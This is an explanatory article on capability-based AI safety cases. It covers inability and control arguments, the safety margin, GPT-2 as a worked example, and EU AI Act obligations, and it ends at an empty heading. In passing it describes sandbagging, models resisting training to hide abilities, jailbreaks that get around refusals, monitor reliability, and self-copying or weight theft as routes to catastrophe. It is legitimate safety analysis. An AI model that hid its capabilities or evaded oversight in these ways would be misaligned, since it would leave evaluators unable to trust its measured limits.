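# Capability arguments for AI safety: showing by a wide margin that a model cannot cause a catastrophe

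## How a capability argument works, and what the margin is for

A capability argument is an argument that an artificial intelligence (AI) system is safe because it is unable to cause a catastrophe. It does not rely on the system behaving well. In one form of the argument, the system could not cause the harm in any setting. In the other, it could not do so under the restrictions people have placed on it. Both forms are most convincing when the system's abilities fall far short of what a catastrophe would require.

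Such arguments usually form part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. They spread to other industries after a run of accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s, when critics doubted that checking a design against fixed rules made developers think hard enough about safety. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: a scope (which system, in which setting, for how long), objectives, arguments and evidence. Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. An objective can be a number. The paper's sample case, offered only as an illustration, treats a chance of one in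 ten million per year of an event with 1,000 or more deaths as already unacceptable.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to catastrophic risk from AI, and researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute have since built templates on its framework. The paper defines a catastrophe as large-scale devastation, such as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. The developer must show that the probability of one stays below an acceptable level, for example 0.1%, over a "deployment window", the period for which the safety case is meant to hold before someone reviews it.

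### The robber and the diamond

Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments using a story in which a robber stands for the AI system and the theft of a diamond stands for the catastrophe. Each argument gives a reason why the robber will not steal the diamond.

There are four ways to argue that a diamond is safe from a robber. An inability argument is that the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet, so the diamond is safe even if nobody guards it. A control argument is that the robber could steal it but is in jail. A trustworthiness argument is that the robber is free and able to steal it but does not. A deference argument is that the owner has hired a security service whose chief executive says the diamond is secure. For AI, deference would mean accepting a credible AI adviser's judgement about the safety of other systems.

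The infant and the jailed robber are the two capability arguments. Neither depends on the robber's intentions, which is much of their appeal. A developer can assume the worst about what a system or its users will try to do and ask only whether they could succeed. A trustworthiness argument can't set intentions aside, and Clymer and colleagues think that a cautious version of it for advanced systems will probably need fundamental research advances.

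Restricting a model adds premises to the safety argument. The model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) must be secure, since a thief could run a stolen copy without any of the restrictions. If a second AI model monitors the first, a trustworthiness argument must show that the monitor is reliable, so a control argument that uses an AI monitor is only partly about capability. The restrictions may also be a customer's, and the customer knows less about the model than its developer does. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worked through the case of a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its product code. They concluded that such a customer would benefit from a ready-made safety case for the model as one component of its own control argument.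 Frontier developers do not currently make these safety cases available.

Control also changes the arithmetic, because an attempt can now fail in two ways: it can come to nothing, or the developer can catch it. Suppose the developer will withdraw all its systems after the first attempt it catches. Let s be the chance that any one attempt at catastrophe succeeds and c the chance that the developer catches it. If the attempts are independent of each other, the chance that one succeeds before the developer catches any is

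s / (s + c).

With s at 0.1% and c at 20%, that comes to about 0.5%. Clymer and colleagues, who give this formula, warn that the independence assumption is unrealistic because a system that fails without getting caught may have learned something about the controls. They suggest giving the system a generous number of practice attempts before measuring s.

### The inability argument, step by step

An inability argument has to hold in any realistic setting, including on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power and after a public release of the weights, when anyone can modify the model.

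The developer first identifies an unacceptable outcome, such as AI systems acquiring destructive power on their own. The developer then identifies a strategy that could lead to it, such as a system operating profitably on the internet and copying itself until it has significant financial resources. Because nobody wants to test that directly, the last step is to choose a proxy task, a safe test that a system must be able to pass if it can carry out the strategy. For this strategy, Clymer and colleagues suggest asking the system to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, using only a web browser. For the risk that terrorists might get a recipe for a biological weapon from a chatbot, they suggest a set of questions about weapon development, with 50% correct answers as the threshold.

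A system that passes the proxy task may still be far from able to cause the catastrophe. Failing the task supports the argument that a system cannot cause it, but only if every way of carrying out the strategy needs an ability that the proxy tests. For example, a system that cannot open a Mechanical Turk account but can find paid work elsewhere would fail the test and could still make money.

To turn failed tests into a claim of safety, the developer needs five subclaims:

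1. The proxies are valid: a system that fails them cannot execute the strategies on the list.
2. The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training of the finished model on a chosen task.
3. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has for those tasks.
4. The inability lasts through the deployment window, even as the model learns or people modify it.
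5. The red team (the people who search for routes to the catastrophe so that the developer can test them) is sufficiently competitive with real users, and with the AI systems themselves, at finding such routes.

Fine-tuning takes up two of the five because it is much harder to show that a model lacks an ability than that it has one. One success proves that a model can do a task, but a failure may only mean that nobody prompted it the right way, and careful prompting alone can raise a model's performance a good deal. So the red team performs the proxy task itself, records how, and trains the model on the recordings. If the model still fails, that is fairly strong evidence that it lacks the ability. Clymer and colleagues preferred this method to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Failure after reinforcement learning is weaker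 evidence because the method does not directly encourage intelligent exploration, and it has nothing to strengthen if the model never happens to succeed.

Training on demonstrations can miss an ability too. The model might be able to do the task in a way the demonstrations don't show. The training run might go badly, or the demonstrations might be too few or too similar. A sufficiently advanced system might also resist the training to keep its ability hidden. How often any of this happens was an open question when the framework appeared, and the framework described the assumptions behind the method as "currently not well understood". The effort to get the best performance out of a model, by prompting, tools or training, is called elicitation, and its weaknesses are also weaknesses of every inability argument.

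A capability argument cannot rest on a model's refusals, because it requires the developer to fine-tune the model on the task, and that is a direct way of training refusals out. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 112 studies, uses the label "capability-oriented" for a broader class of arguments, which includes containment, enforced limits, and a model's inherent inability or refusal. One of its sample arguments combines the statement that a system cannot cause serious harm however anyone modifies or uses it with the statement that safety training makes it refuse forbidden requests across the scenarios tested. The second statement does not support the first, because a model that refuses to explain a dangerous procedure may still know the procedure. Refusals have also been observed only on the inputs people have tried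 so far, and Buhl and colleagues noted in 2024 that users had found it easy to get around them with jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safety training.

A model that refuses to do something may still be able to do it. Clymer and colleagues treat refusal as behaviour and put it under trustworthiness, along with resistance to jailbreaks. When a filter outside the model does the blocking, both papers treat it as a control. Lee and colleagues intend their categories to overlap, so the disagreement is mostly about words. But it matters in practice, because a developer who counts refusal as inability will report a wider margin than the model has.

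### Which subclaims a wide margin supports

The margin of safety is the distance between a system's measured capability and the capability the harm would require. Clymer and colleagues also once call it a "margin of error." They want to measure it on a continuous scale, built from component tasks and easier versions of the full task, so that the developer can see how far the model gets before it fails.

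A wide margin is most useful for the subclaims that concern amounts. If fine-tuning brings out most of a model's ability but not all of it, the true level is somewhat above the measured one, and a wide margin covers the difference. It also covers growth in ability during the deployment window. A model that keeps learning from its users might, after hundreds of conversations with biology professors, work out steps that it did not know when it was tested. Outsiders may also write better scaffolding, which is software around the model that gives it tools, memory or repeated attempts. A red team is unlikely to find the best scaffolding for a given task, so Clymer and colleagues ask the developer to show a margin large enough that progress in scaffolding will probably not close it. The developer could instead watch for such progress and withdraw the model in time, but nobody can withdraw a model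 whose weights are public, so the argument for an open-weight model has to rely on the margin alone.

A wide margin helps with one kind of mistake in choosing a proxy task. If the proxy is a little harder than the real strategy, a model that narrowly fails it might still carry out the strategy, while a model that fails a much easier version probably could not. But if the proxy tests the wrong ability entirely, failing it by a wide margin is not evidence that the model can't carry out the strategy.

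The margin doesn't cover strategies nobody thought of, because the developer measures how far the model is from succeeding only at the strategies on its list. A model might be far from able to run a profitable business online but close to able to talk an employee into copying a file for it, and if nobody listed persuasion, none of the tests would measure it. Very weak models, such as the small early language model GPT-2, are a partial exception, since almost any strategy for causing a catastrophe takes some skill that they lack. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing a system's ability to plan, reasoning that a poor planner will not devise a strategy that the red team missed. That seems right for a system acting alone, but it is less reassuring about human attackers, who bring their own plan and may need the model for only one missing piece.

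A second search for dangers, by other people, might help. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators review each safety case alongside a "risk case", in which outside experts argue that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering at the University of York, object that risk cases began as a replacement for safety cases and that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence reviewed the idea and rejected it. Their objection applies to this method, but an inability argument still needs a second search, which no test result can replace.

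They also object more broadly that AI developers argue from tests at the point of release. They write that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and that firing birds at a propeller is one step among many. A developer who reports that tests found nothing wrong has offered only that one step. The comparison is only partly apt, because engineers design a wing to bear a known load, while nobody designs an upper limit into a language model's abilities. As Lee and colleagues stress, developers discover those abilities after training. An inability argument therefore has to rely on tests more than an aircraft's safety case does. Still, the training record can also supply evidence. The amount of computation used to train a model gives some basis for predicting what it can do, and a test score well below the prediction should make a developer suspect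 the test.

### The margin as bookkeeping

How wide is wide enough? Clymer and colleagues ask for a "large" margin and give neither a figure nor a formula. The requirement fits into one line of bookkeeping, which is a simplification for the reader's use and comes from none of the works cited:

T − C > E + G + M

T is the capability threshold, the level of ability at which the harm becomes possible, and C is the measured capability. The margin is T − C, and it has to cover three quantities: E, the elicitation shortfall, which is how far the test result fell below the best performance existing methods could have produced; G, the growth in capability during the deployment window; and M, the measurement error. All five quantities must be expressed on the same scale.

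On an invented scale, the harm requires 60 points and the model scores 25, so the margin is 35. If the developer allows 10 points for elicitation, 15 for growth and 5 for measurement error, the total is 30 and the argument holds with 5 points to spare. If the developer then doubles the deployment window and growth doubles with it, the total rises to 45 and the argument fails, even though the model and its test results have not changed.

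Buhl and colleagues include a buffer of this kind in their sample safety case. The buffer allows for a year of expected improvement in scaffolding and prompting, and for additional training that uses more than 10% of the original training run's computation. In the terms above, it is a stated value for G. Once real improvements exceed that value, the developer has to prepare a new case.

The line is less exact than it looks. Somebody has to choose T, usually by asking experts or working through scenarios, and Buhl and colleagues call justifying thresholds a core challenge for inability arguments. If there is an easier way to cause the catastrophe than any on the list, the true T is lower than the written one, and no test of the model reveals by how much. E is also uncertain. Ordinary shortfalls are probably modest, but E could be very large if a model deliberately underperforms on tests, which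 researchers call sandbagging. C should also describe what the developer deploys, which may be thousands of copies at once. Clymer and colleagues raise the possibility that many systems could together develop a weapon that no single one could, and propose measuring how the quality of the work changes as the number of systems goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000.

Measurement error is the easiest of the three terms on the right to calculate. Suppose a model attempts the full dangerous task 30 times in a safe imitation of the real setting and fails every time. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − p)^30. That chance is 5% when p is about 9.5%, so 0 successes out of 30 is compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with a true success rate of roughly 10%. An attacker can try again, and at 10% per attempt, 20 independent attempts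 would produce at least one success about 88% of the time.

More attempts lower the upper limit, but slowly. The developer needs about 300 failures in a row to bring it down to 1%, and about 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1%. This soon becomes impractical when each attempt takes hours of computation and some expert supervision.

The same 30 attempts can provide stronger evidence if the model is tested on an easier task. Suppose the full task requires three steps in succession, each at least as hard as a simple exercise, and the model fails the exercise 30 times out of 30. Its true success rate on the exercise may again be as high as 10%. If success at each step is independent, the limit for the full task is 10% × 10% × 10%, or 0.1%. Testing the full task directly would take about 3,000 failed attempts to establish the same limit. But a model that can do one step may be able to do all three,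 and an attacker can repeat a failed step, so the true gain is smaller, perhaps much smaller. Easier tasks also have an advantage that does not depend on independence. A model that almost succeeds at the full task and a model that cannot even start it both score zero, and only easier versions reveal the difference.

### What "strong" means, and why the argument does not scale

Clymer and colleagues rate each argument as weak, moderate or strong on three criteria. They rate inability arguments "strong" for maximum strength. By their definition, a strong argument could bring the risk of catastrophe below an acceptable level without help from other arguments. A moderate one needs others of similar strength beside it, and a weak one can only supplement others. The rating applies to the best version of the argument that anyone could make, so a particular developer's version may fall well short.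 It is also the judgement of four authors, based on reasoning rather than measurement. Because future modifications are so hard to rule out, the rating holds only if the developer demonstrates a large margin.

Inability arguments rate between moderate and strong on practicality. Developers can run the tests now, but working out when fine-tuning reveals an ability might take significant research. This also affects the strength rating, because until someone can put a bound on E, nobody knows exactly how large the margin has to be.

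The third criterion is scalability, or how capable a system can become before the argument stops working. For a moderate score, an argument must still apply to systems that automate at least half of all cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, in one of the ten largest economies. Inability arguments score weak because a system that could do half of a country's mental work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities on the list, such as earning enough money online to support itself and copying itself. C would then exceed T, leaving no margin.

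Both ratings follow from the fact that the argument rests entirely on what the system cannot do. The less a system can do, the wider the margin and the safer the conclusion. But making a model more useful tends to narrow the margin, because many of the skills that make it worth paying for are also needed to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases for frontier AI to rely on inability, partly because developers already had the tests, and expected the argument to lose its central place as capabilities grew.

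Control arguments have the same maximum strength but score higher on scalability (moderate to strong), because a developer can tighten the restrictions as the system improves. Complete isolation scores lower because most cognitive work requires contact with the world. When a model is nearing the threshold, a developer has few ways left to keep the inability argument. A shorter deployment window reduces G, and more test attempts reduce M. Better elicitation reduces E by raising C, but it may show that the model has already crossed the threshold.

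## GPT-2: a small model that clearly could not cause a catastrophe

Clymer and colleagues give the language model GPT-2 as an example of a wide margin. They say only that it "is unlikely to cause a catastrophe", without giving reasons. Most of the reasons to believe this still hold seven years after the model appeared. The model's small size is one reason that does not hold for newer models, although it sounds convincing.

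In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (weights) trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. It could continue a given opening in the same style for a page or more, and on familiar topics such as Brexit about half of its attempts were reasonable. It also beat the previous records on several language tests without being trained for them.

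GPT-2 failed in basic ways. It repeated itself, changed topic abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water. It scored 70.7% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what a pronoun in a sentence refers to. People score over 92% on it, and guessing gives about half. GPT-2 scored 63.2% on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, against more than 95% for people. But it scored 93.3% on a test of filling in missing nouns in children's books, against 96% for people. Someone who looked only at that test would have concluded that GPT-2 was close to human ability.

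### What OpenAI was worried about

OpenAI withheld the full model at first. It published a version with 117 million parameters in February 2019 and one with 345 million in May, and shared the larger versions with selected partners. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that OpenAI released four sizes of the model over nine months. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. It did not list weapons or a system acting on its own, though it allowed for uses that nobody could yet anticipate.

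An inability argument about fake text would have failed, because GPT-2 was best at producing plausible text. OpenAI instead defended the May release because it judged the risk of misuse to be substantially lower than for the full model and believed that many others could already train something similar. GPT-2 had almost no safety margin for fake text but a very wide one for catastrophe, so a claim that a model is "incapable" should specify the harm.

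Large-scale fraud or disinformation using fake text might do enough damage to count as a catastrophe, but Clymer and colleagues say that an AI system causes a catastrophe only if the event would have been unlikely without the system's direct involvement. People using GPT-2 needed a few tries to get a good sample and had to pick it out themselves. A campaign that did billions of dollars in damage would also have needed people to plan it, run the accounts and move the money, and those people could have hired writers. This is probably the least secure part of the case for GPT-2, since it depends on a judgement about what people could have done without the model.

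Releasing a model in stages gives the developer time to watch for misuse, but it can't replace a wide margin between what the model can do and what a catastrophe would require. Stability AI at first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* notes that the weights leaked 12 days later. OpenAI eventually published all of GPT-2's weights on purpose.

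### The argument written out

Besides the weapon recipe and the self-copying online business, Clymer and colleagues list another route to catastrophe, in which a system breaks into a laboratory's servers to steal a more powerful model. Together, these routes require expert knowledge, long-range planning and the use of software tools. GPT-2 fell short on all three, even on tasks far easier than those these routes involve.

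The clearest evidence concerns GPT-2's ability to carry out long plans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) estimated that GPT-2 has a time horizon of 2 seconds, meaning that it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 2 seconds. In one of the paper's 3-second tasks, the model has to pick the shell script out of four files, and the correct file is named "run.sh". Building a profitable online business would take a person weeks, and a single 40-hour week is 72,000 times as long as 2 seconds.

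The 2-second figure is a rough estimate. GPT-2 attempted only the 66 shortest tasks, which take people between 1 and 30 seconds. For roughly 100 longer tasks, Kwa and colleagues assumed a score of zero without running the model, on the grounds that GPT-3, its far more capable successor, scored zero on them. They found that leaving out the assumed zeros made almost no difference. Some of the short tasks are also multiple-choice questions that a model can get right by luck a quarter of the time. Their formula does not correct for guessing, so the true figure may be below 2 seconds. That error would overstate GPT-2's ability, which makes the safety argument more cautious. When their organisation enlarged its set of tasks, it did not test GPT-2 again, and METR (2026) reused the older estimate.

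Kwa and colleagues did not run GPT-2 on the longer tasks because it can take in only a short stretch of text at a time, too short for the software that lets a model run commands and read the results. An agent's input has to include its instructions, its past actions and their outcomes, and these would not fit in GPT-2's. This suggests that anyone trying to turn GPT-2 into an agent would have struggled to get started, though it does not prove that the model could never use a tool, since someone could write more compact software.

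The evidence about GPT-2's expert knowledge is weaker. OpenAI found that the model could perform poorly on highly technical or esoteric content and that its question-answering scores were far below the best of the time. A test of weapons knowledge would have given better evidence. Still, a recipe for a weapon has to be right at every step, which was unlikely from a model that could not reliably track what a pronoun referred to.

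The argument is strictly incomplete because the method includes a fine-tuning step, and OpenAI wrote in 2019 that it had "yet to do thorough experiments" with fine-tuning, even on ordinary tasks. It is still convincing because fine-tuning would have had to turn a model that could do 2 seconds of work into one that could do weeks of work.

### How much improvement the margin could absorb

GPT-2's weights are public, so the argument also has to account for techniques invented since its release that could make it more capable. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to measure how much such techniques help. It considers techniques that people apply to a finished model, such as prompting it to reason step by step or letting it use a calculator. A technique's "compute-equivalent gain" is how much extra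 training computation would have improved the results equally.

Suppose adding a technique improves a model trained with an amount of computation C. If matching the improved score without the technique would take a larger amount, C′, the gain is C′ / C. In one example, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 answers to each mathematics problem, and a second model, trained to recognise correct solutions, picked the best. The pair outscored a model with 175 billion parameters that had taken about 26 times as much computation to train, so the gain was more than 26.

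Most of the techniques surveyed improved performance more than a 5-fold increase in training computation would, and some improved it more than a 20-fold increase would. The extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run, so many people who could never train a large model themselves could afford it.

Applying this to GPT-2 requires an estimate of its training computation, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). A standard rule estimates the FLOP for one pass through the training text as 6 times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words). GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of text contain about 12 billion tokens, so one pass takes about 10^20 FLOP. OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of passes, but a reasonable working figure for the total is 2 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 20 passes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that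 tracks the computation behind AI models, places GPT-2 below 10^23 FLOP. Reaching 10^23 would have taken nearly a thousand passes, so the true figure is almost certainly well below that.

Two 20-fold gains together give a factor of 400. The table compares the result with two later models, using the estimates Davidson and colleagues cite for them.

| Model | Training computation, or its equivalent (FLOP) |
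|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 × 10^21 |
| GPT-2 with one 20-fold gain | 4 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| GPT-2 with two 20-fold gains | 8 × 10^23 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 |

The improved GPT-2 comes out somewhat above GPT-3 and at one twenty-fifth of GPT-4's level. GPT-3 scored zero on every task in the longer set. The GPT-4 figure is an estimate, though Epoch AI counts the original GPT-4 among the models known to exceed 10^25 FLOP.

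GPT-4 is a cautious stand-in for the danger threshold. A year after its release, Clymer and colleagues wrote that AI systems at the time seemed "utterly incapable" of causing unacceptable outcomes. Kinniment and colleagues (2023) tested four agents built on language models of that period on tasks related to surviving and copying themselves online. According to Davidson and colleagues, the agents could generally search a computer's files for a password, but none managed to create a Bitcoin wallet.

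If we use the previous section's accounting and count each power of ten as one point, the margin T − C is at least 4 points, because GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-2. The growth allowance G, for a factor of 400, is 2.6 points. That leaves 1.4 points for imperfect elicitation and measurement error.

Some of the errors in this sum make GPT-2 look more dangerous than it is. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the gains shrink when people stack several techniques on the same task, so two 20-fold gains may combine to much less than a 400-fold gain. They also found that larger models often benefit more. Small versions of one model struggled to learn to use tools at all, and worked examples in the prompt did little for small models. None of the gains comes from an experiment on GPT-2. The comparison with GPT-4 also ignores four years of better training methods, which made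 each unit of computation more effective for GPT-4 than for GPT-2.

Other errors run the opposite way, because gains can exceed 20-fold. When developers trained versions of GPT-3 to follow instructions, human raters' preference for the output rose as much as it would have with 3,900 times more computation. The same gain would put GPT-2 within a factor of three of GPT-4 in computation. Davidson and colleagues call the figure overly optimistic, because the training aimed directly at pleasing raters, and many other tests showed little or no improvement. They also say that the measure stops being meaningful when a technique lets a model do something that no unaided model can do, as agent software often does. A safety argument most needs to anticipate that kind of improvement.

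The computation figures are therefore a useful check, but they would not be enough on their own. The results on simple tasks matter more, because a model that cannot follow a paragraph is a poor starting point for any of these techniques.

GPT-2's weights have been public for nearly seven years, and nobody has traced a catastrophe to them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone with bad intentions has long had access to better models.

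### Why small size is not a lasting reason

Results from only a few years after GPT-2 count against generalising from it to say that any model with 1.5 billion parameters is too small to be dangerous. Davidson and colleagues report that a version of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters, fewer than GPT-2 has, was trained to follow instructions and then outperformed the ordinary version with 175 billion parameters on one test of truthfulness and two of summarising.

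Small models can also learn from large ones. Davidson and colleagues describe Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on detailed answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests, although ChatGPT had probably taken about 10 times as much computation to train. The extra training took about 2.5% as much computation as Orca's original training. The method needs a better model as a teacher, so what a small model can learn this way depends partly on how good the largest models have become. A developer who publishes a small model's weights can't know how good the teachers will be in five years.

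Training computation is a better guide to ability than the number of parameters, but it also goes out of date. Suppose that improved methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. From 2019 to 2026, the reduction would be a factor of 3^7, or about 2,200, so a developer could reproduce GPT-2's abilities with about 10^18 FLOP. After six years of such progress, reproducing GPT-3's abilities would take about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, a fifth of what GPT-2 originally needed. GPT-4's abilities would still require about 370 times GPT-2's original computation, and at the same rate, a developer could not reproduce them with that original amount until about 2031.

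The total saving in computation over seven years depends heavily on the annual rate. It would be a factor of 128 at 2-fold a year and about 16,000 at 4-fold. At any of these rates, a fixed amount of computation can produce a more capable model every year, so laws that use computation to decide which models need scrutiny have a problem, because a limit that was cautious when set becomes less so.

Large amounts of computation don't guarantee dangerous abilities either. According to Epoch AI, the first models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP were AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017. Each took at least 50 times the working figure for GPT-2's training computation, and they could only play the board game Go.

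A model can trail the best closed models and still be close to causing harm, so the lag that developers of open-weight models may cite as a reason for confidence does not establish a margin of safety. The best models also keep improving. In January 2026 METR put the longest time horizon in its table at 320 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, and estimated that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. An open-weight model a full year behind on that trend would have a time horizon of about 46 minutes. That is roughly 1,400 times GPT-2's, though the comparison is loose because METR measured GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on different sets of tasks. If the trend stays steady, a one-year lag only delays an open-weight model's reaching a given threshold by a year.

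## European law: compute thresholds and a required safety margin

The European Union's AI Act applies a form of capability argument to general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have extra duties, and a developer can avoid them by showing that its model does not present that risk. The amount of computation used to train a model determines who has to prove whether it presents systemic risk.

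The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at a given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. The Act also defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison, as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The capability threshold in an inability argument does not change as the leading models improve, so a model two years behind them could lack high-impact capabilities in law and still be able to help someone build a weapon.

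### Who has to prove what

Under Article 51 of the *EU AI Act*, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. This threshold is about 5,000 times the working figure for GPT-2's training compute and half the estimate for GPT-4's.

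Once a model crosses the compute threshold, the burden of proof is on its provider, the Act's term for the company that puts the model on the market. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider may send "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. If the arguments do not convince the Commission, the model remains classified as having systemic risk, so inconclusive evidence counts against the provider, as it does in a safety case.

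A model below the compute threshold is not presumed to have high-impact capabilities, but its provider must still notify the Commission if it has them. Otherwise, the Commission must justify designating the model, using criteria in an annex to the Act. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. After designation, the burden moves to the provider, who must wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment and must then offer "objective, detailed and new reasons".

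Providers of two almost equally capable models can thus face opposite burdens of proof. If one model took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train and the other 9 × 10^24, the first provider has to prove that its model poses no systemic risk, while the second can usually wait for the Commission to prove that its model does.

### What the safety margin must cover

A provider whose model has systemic risk can use a voluntary code to show that it meets its duties. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as an adequate tool for this and lists its signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta is not on the list. Providers that do not sign must show compliance another way.

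Independent experts wrote the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). It lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, Measure 4.1 requires the provider to define measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The provider may also use other measures to define the tiers.

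An unreached tier does not establish a wide margin, since it could begin just above the model's score. Measure 4.1 therefore also requires a "safety margin" when the provider decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must take account of limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

- The sources of the risk, for example if the model's capabilities improve after the assessment. In the bookkeeping used earlier, this is G, the allowance for growth.
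- The assessment itself. The examples given are weak elicitation (E) and the historical accuracy of similar assessments, which bears on both E and measurement error (M). A provider whose last three models all proved more capable than its tests suggested should widen the margin this time.
- The safeguards, which users might get around or switch off. An inability argument has no equivalent term, because it assumes that the safeguards are gone.

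The third item matters because the Code does not require a model to be incapable of causing a catastrophe. A provider may judge the risk from a very capable model acceptable because filters and refusal training keep it low. But Measure 7.3 requires the provider to report both the risk with safeguards in place and the risk from the model "fully elicited". The AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, can compare the two to see how much of the claimed safety comes from what the model cannot do.

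The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) does not put a number on the margin, which need only be "appropriate for the systemic risk". The provider judges how wide it should be, subject to the AI Office's review. It must explain the margin in a report to the Office and list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail (Measure 7.2). For its most capable models, the provider must usually update the report at least every six months (Measure 7.6), which in effect limits the deployment window.

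### Comparison with a model already assessed

A provider can also argue by comparison, because Appendix 2 of the Code allows a model to count as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on a particular risk. The provider then does not have to arrange independent evaluations for that risk or give outside researchers free access to the model to study it. If the model qualifies on every identified risk, the provider also no longer has to make the six-monthly updates. It still has to identify the risks and send the AI Office a report justifying the comparison. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos of SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI developers' risk management, called this a "pretty broad ranging clause" and one reason the Code concentrates on the most advanced models.

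Suppose a company plans to train a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, using 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The run will take about 58 days and will cross the legal threshold on day 29. But the company knows from its plan that the model will cross the threshold, so the two-week period for notifying the Commission begins before day 29, and probably before training starts. The finished model scores below a reference model that the company has already assessed.

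That result is not enough to rebut the presumption under Article 52. The reference model may present a systemic risk that the company judged acceptable only because of the model's safeguards, and a slightly weaker model may present the same risk. To avoid classification, the company would have to show that something specific about its new model removes the risk, such as a training run that went badly and left it far behind the leading models on every dangerous skill.

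The Code's comparison is easier to satisfy, but the company has to establish all of the following:

1. The reference model qualifies. The company must know enough about its design, abilities and safeguards, and must have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The model must also have either gone through the Code's full assessment or been on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025.
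2. The new model creates no materially different way for the harm to come about.
3. Its scores on relevant "light-weight benchmarks" are all equal to or below the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The company may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
4. There are "no known differences" in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds for thinking it is higher.

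Where the company lacks information about the reference model, or its measurements are imprecise, it must also incorporate "a sufficiently wide safety margin".

Suppose the reference model scores 40% on a cyberattack test with 200 questions and the new model scores 34%. If the two models were equally able and their results independent, the new model would still score at least 6 points lower about 11% of the time, so the gap is weak evidence that it is less capable. With 2,000 questions and the same scores, the chance would be below 0.01%. A provider that relies on short, cheap benchmarks therefore needs either many questions or a large gap.

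Even a precise comparison can mislead if the two models have different tools. The reference model may answer questions in a chat window, while the company sells the new one as an agent that can browse the web and run code. The agent could cause more harm even if it knows less. The second condition should catch this, but only if the company thinks through what the tools make possible, because a question-and-answer test will not measure their effect.

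Specialisation causes a similar problem. A model trained heavily on laboratory protocols could score lower than the reference model in general knowledge, mathematics and programming and still give better advice on growing a virus. The Code treats each risk separately and requires every relevant score to be no higher than the reference model's, so one good virology benchmark would reveal the problem. A company that left virology out of its tests could miss it, because all the scores it saw would be lower.

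The hardest error to detect is a lenient assessment of the reference model. Lower scores show that the new model's safety margin is at least as wide as the reference model's, but they don't show that the new model is safe if the reference model had almost no margin. A model on the market before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's assessment, provided the company has no reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or take on the full duties, and the new model can stay on sale in the meantime.

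Small increases could also add up. In the earlier invented example, the margin was 35 points and the allowances took up 30. If each of three successors scores 2 points more than its predecessor, the margin falls to 29 and the argument fails, though each increase looked minor. Appendix 2 does not clearly rule out such a chain. The AI Office could reasonably insist that a model that skipped parts of the assessment cannot serve as the next reference.

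### The dispute over compute thresholds

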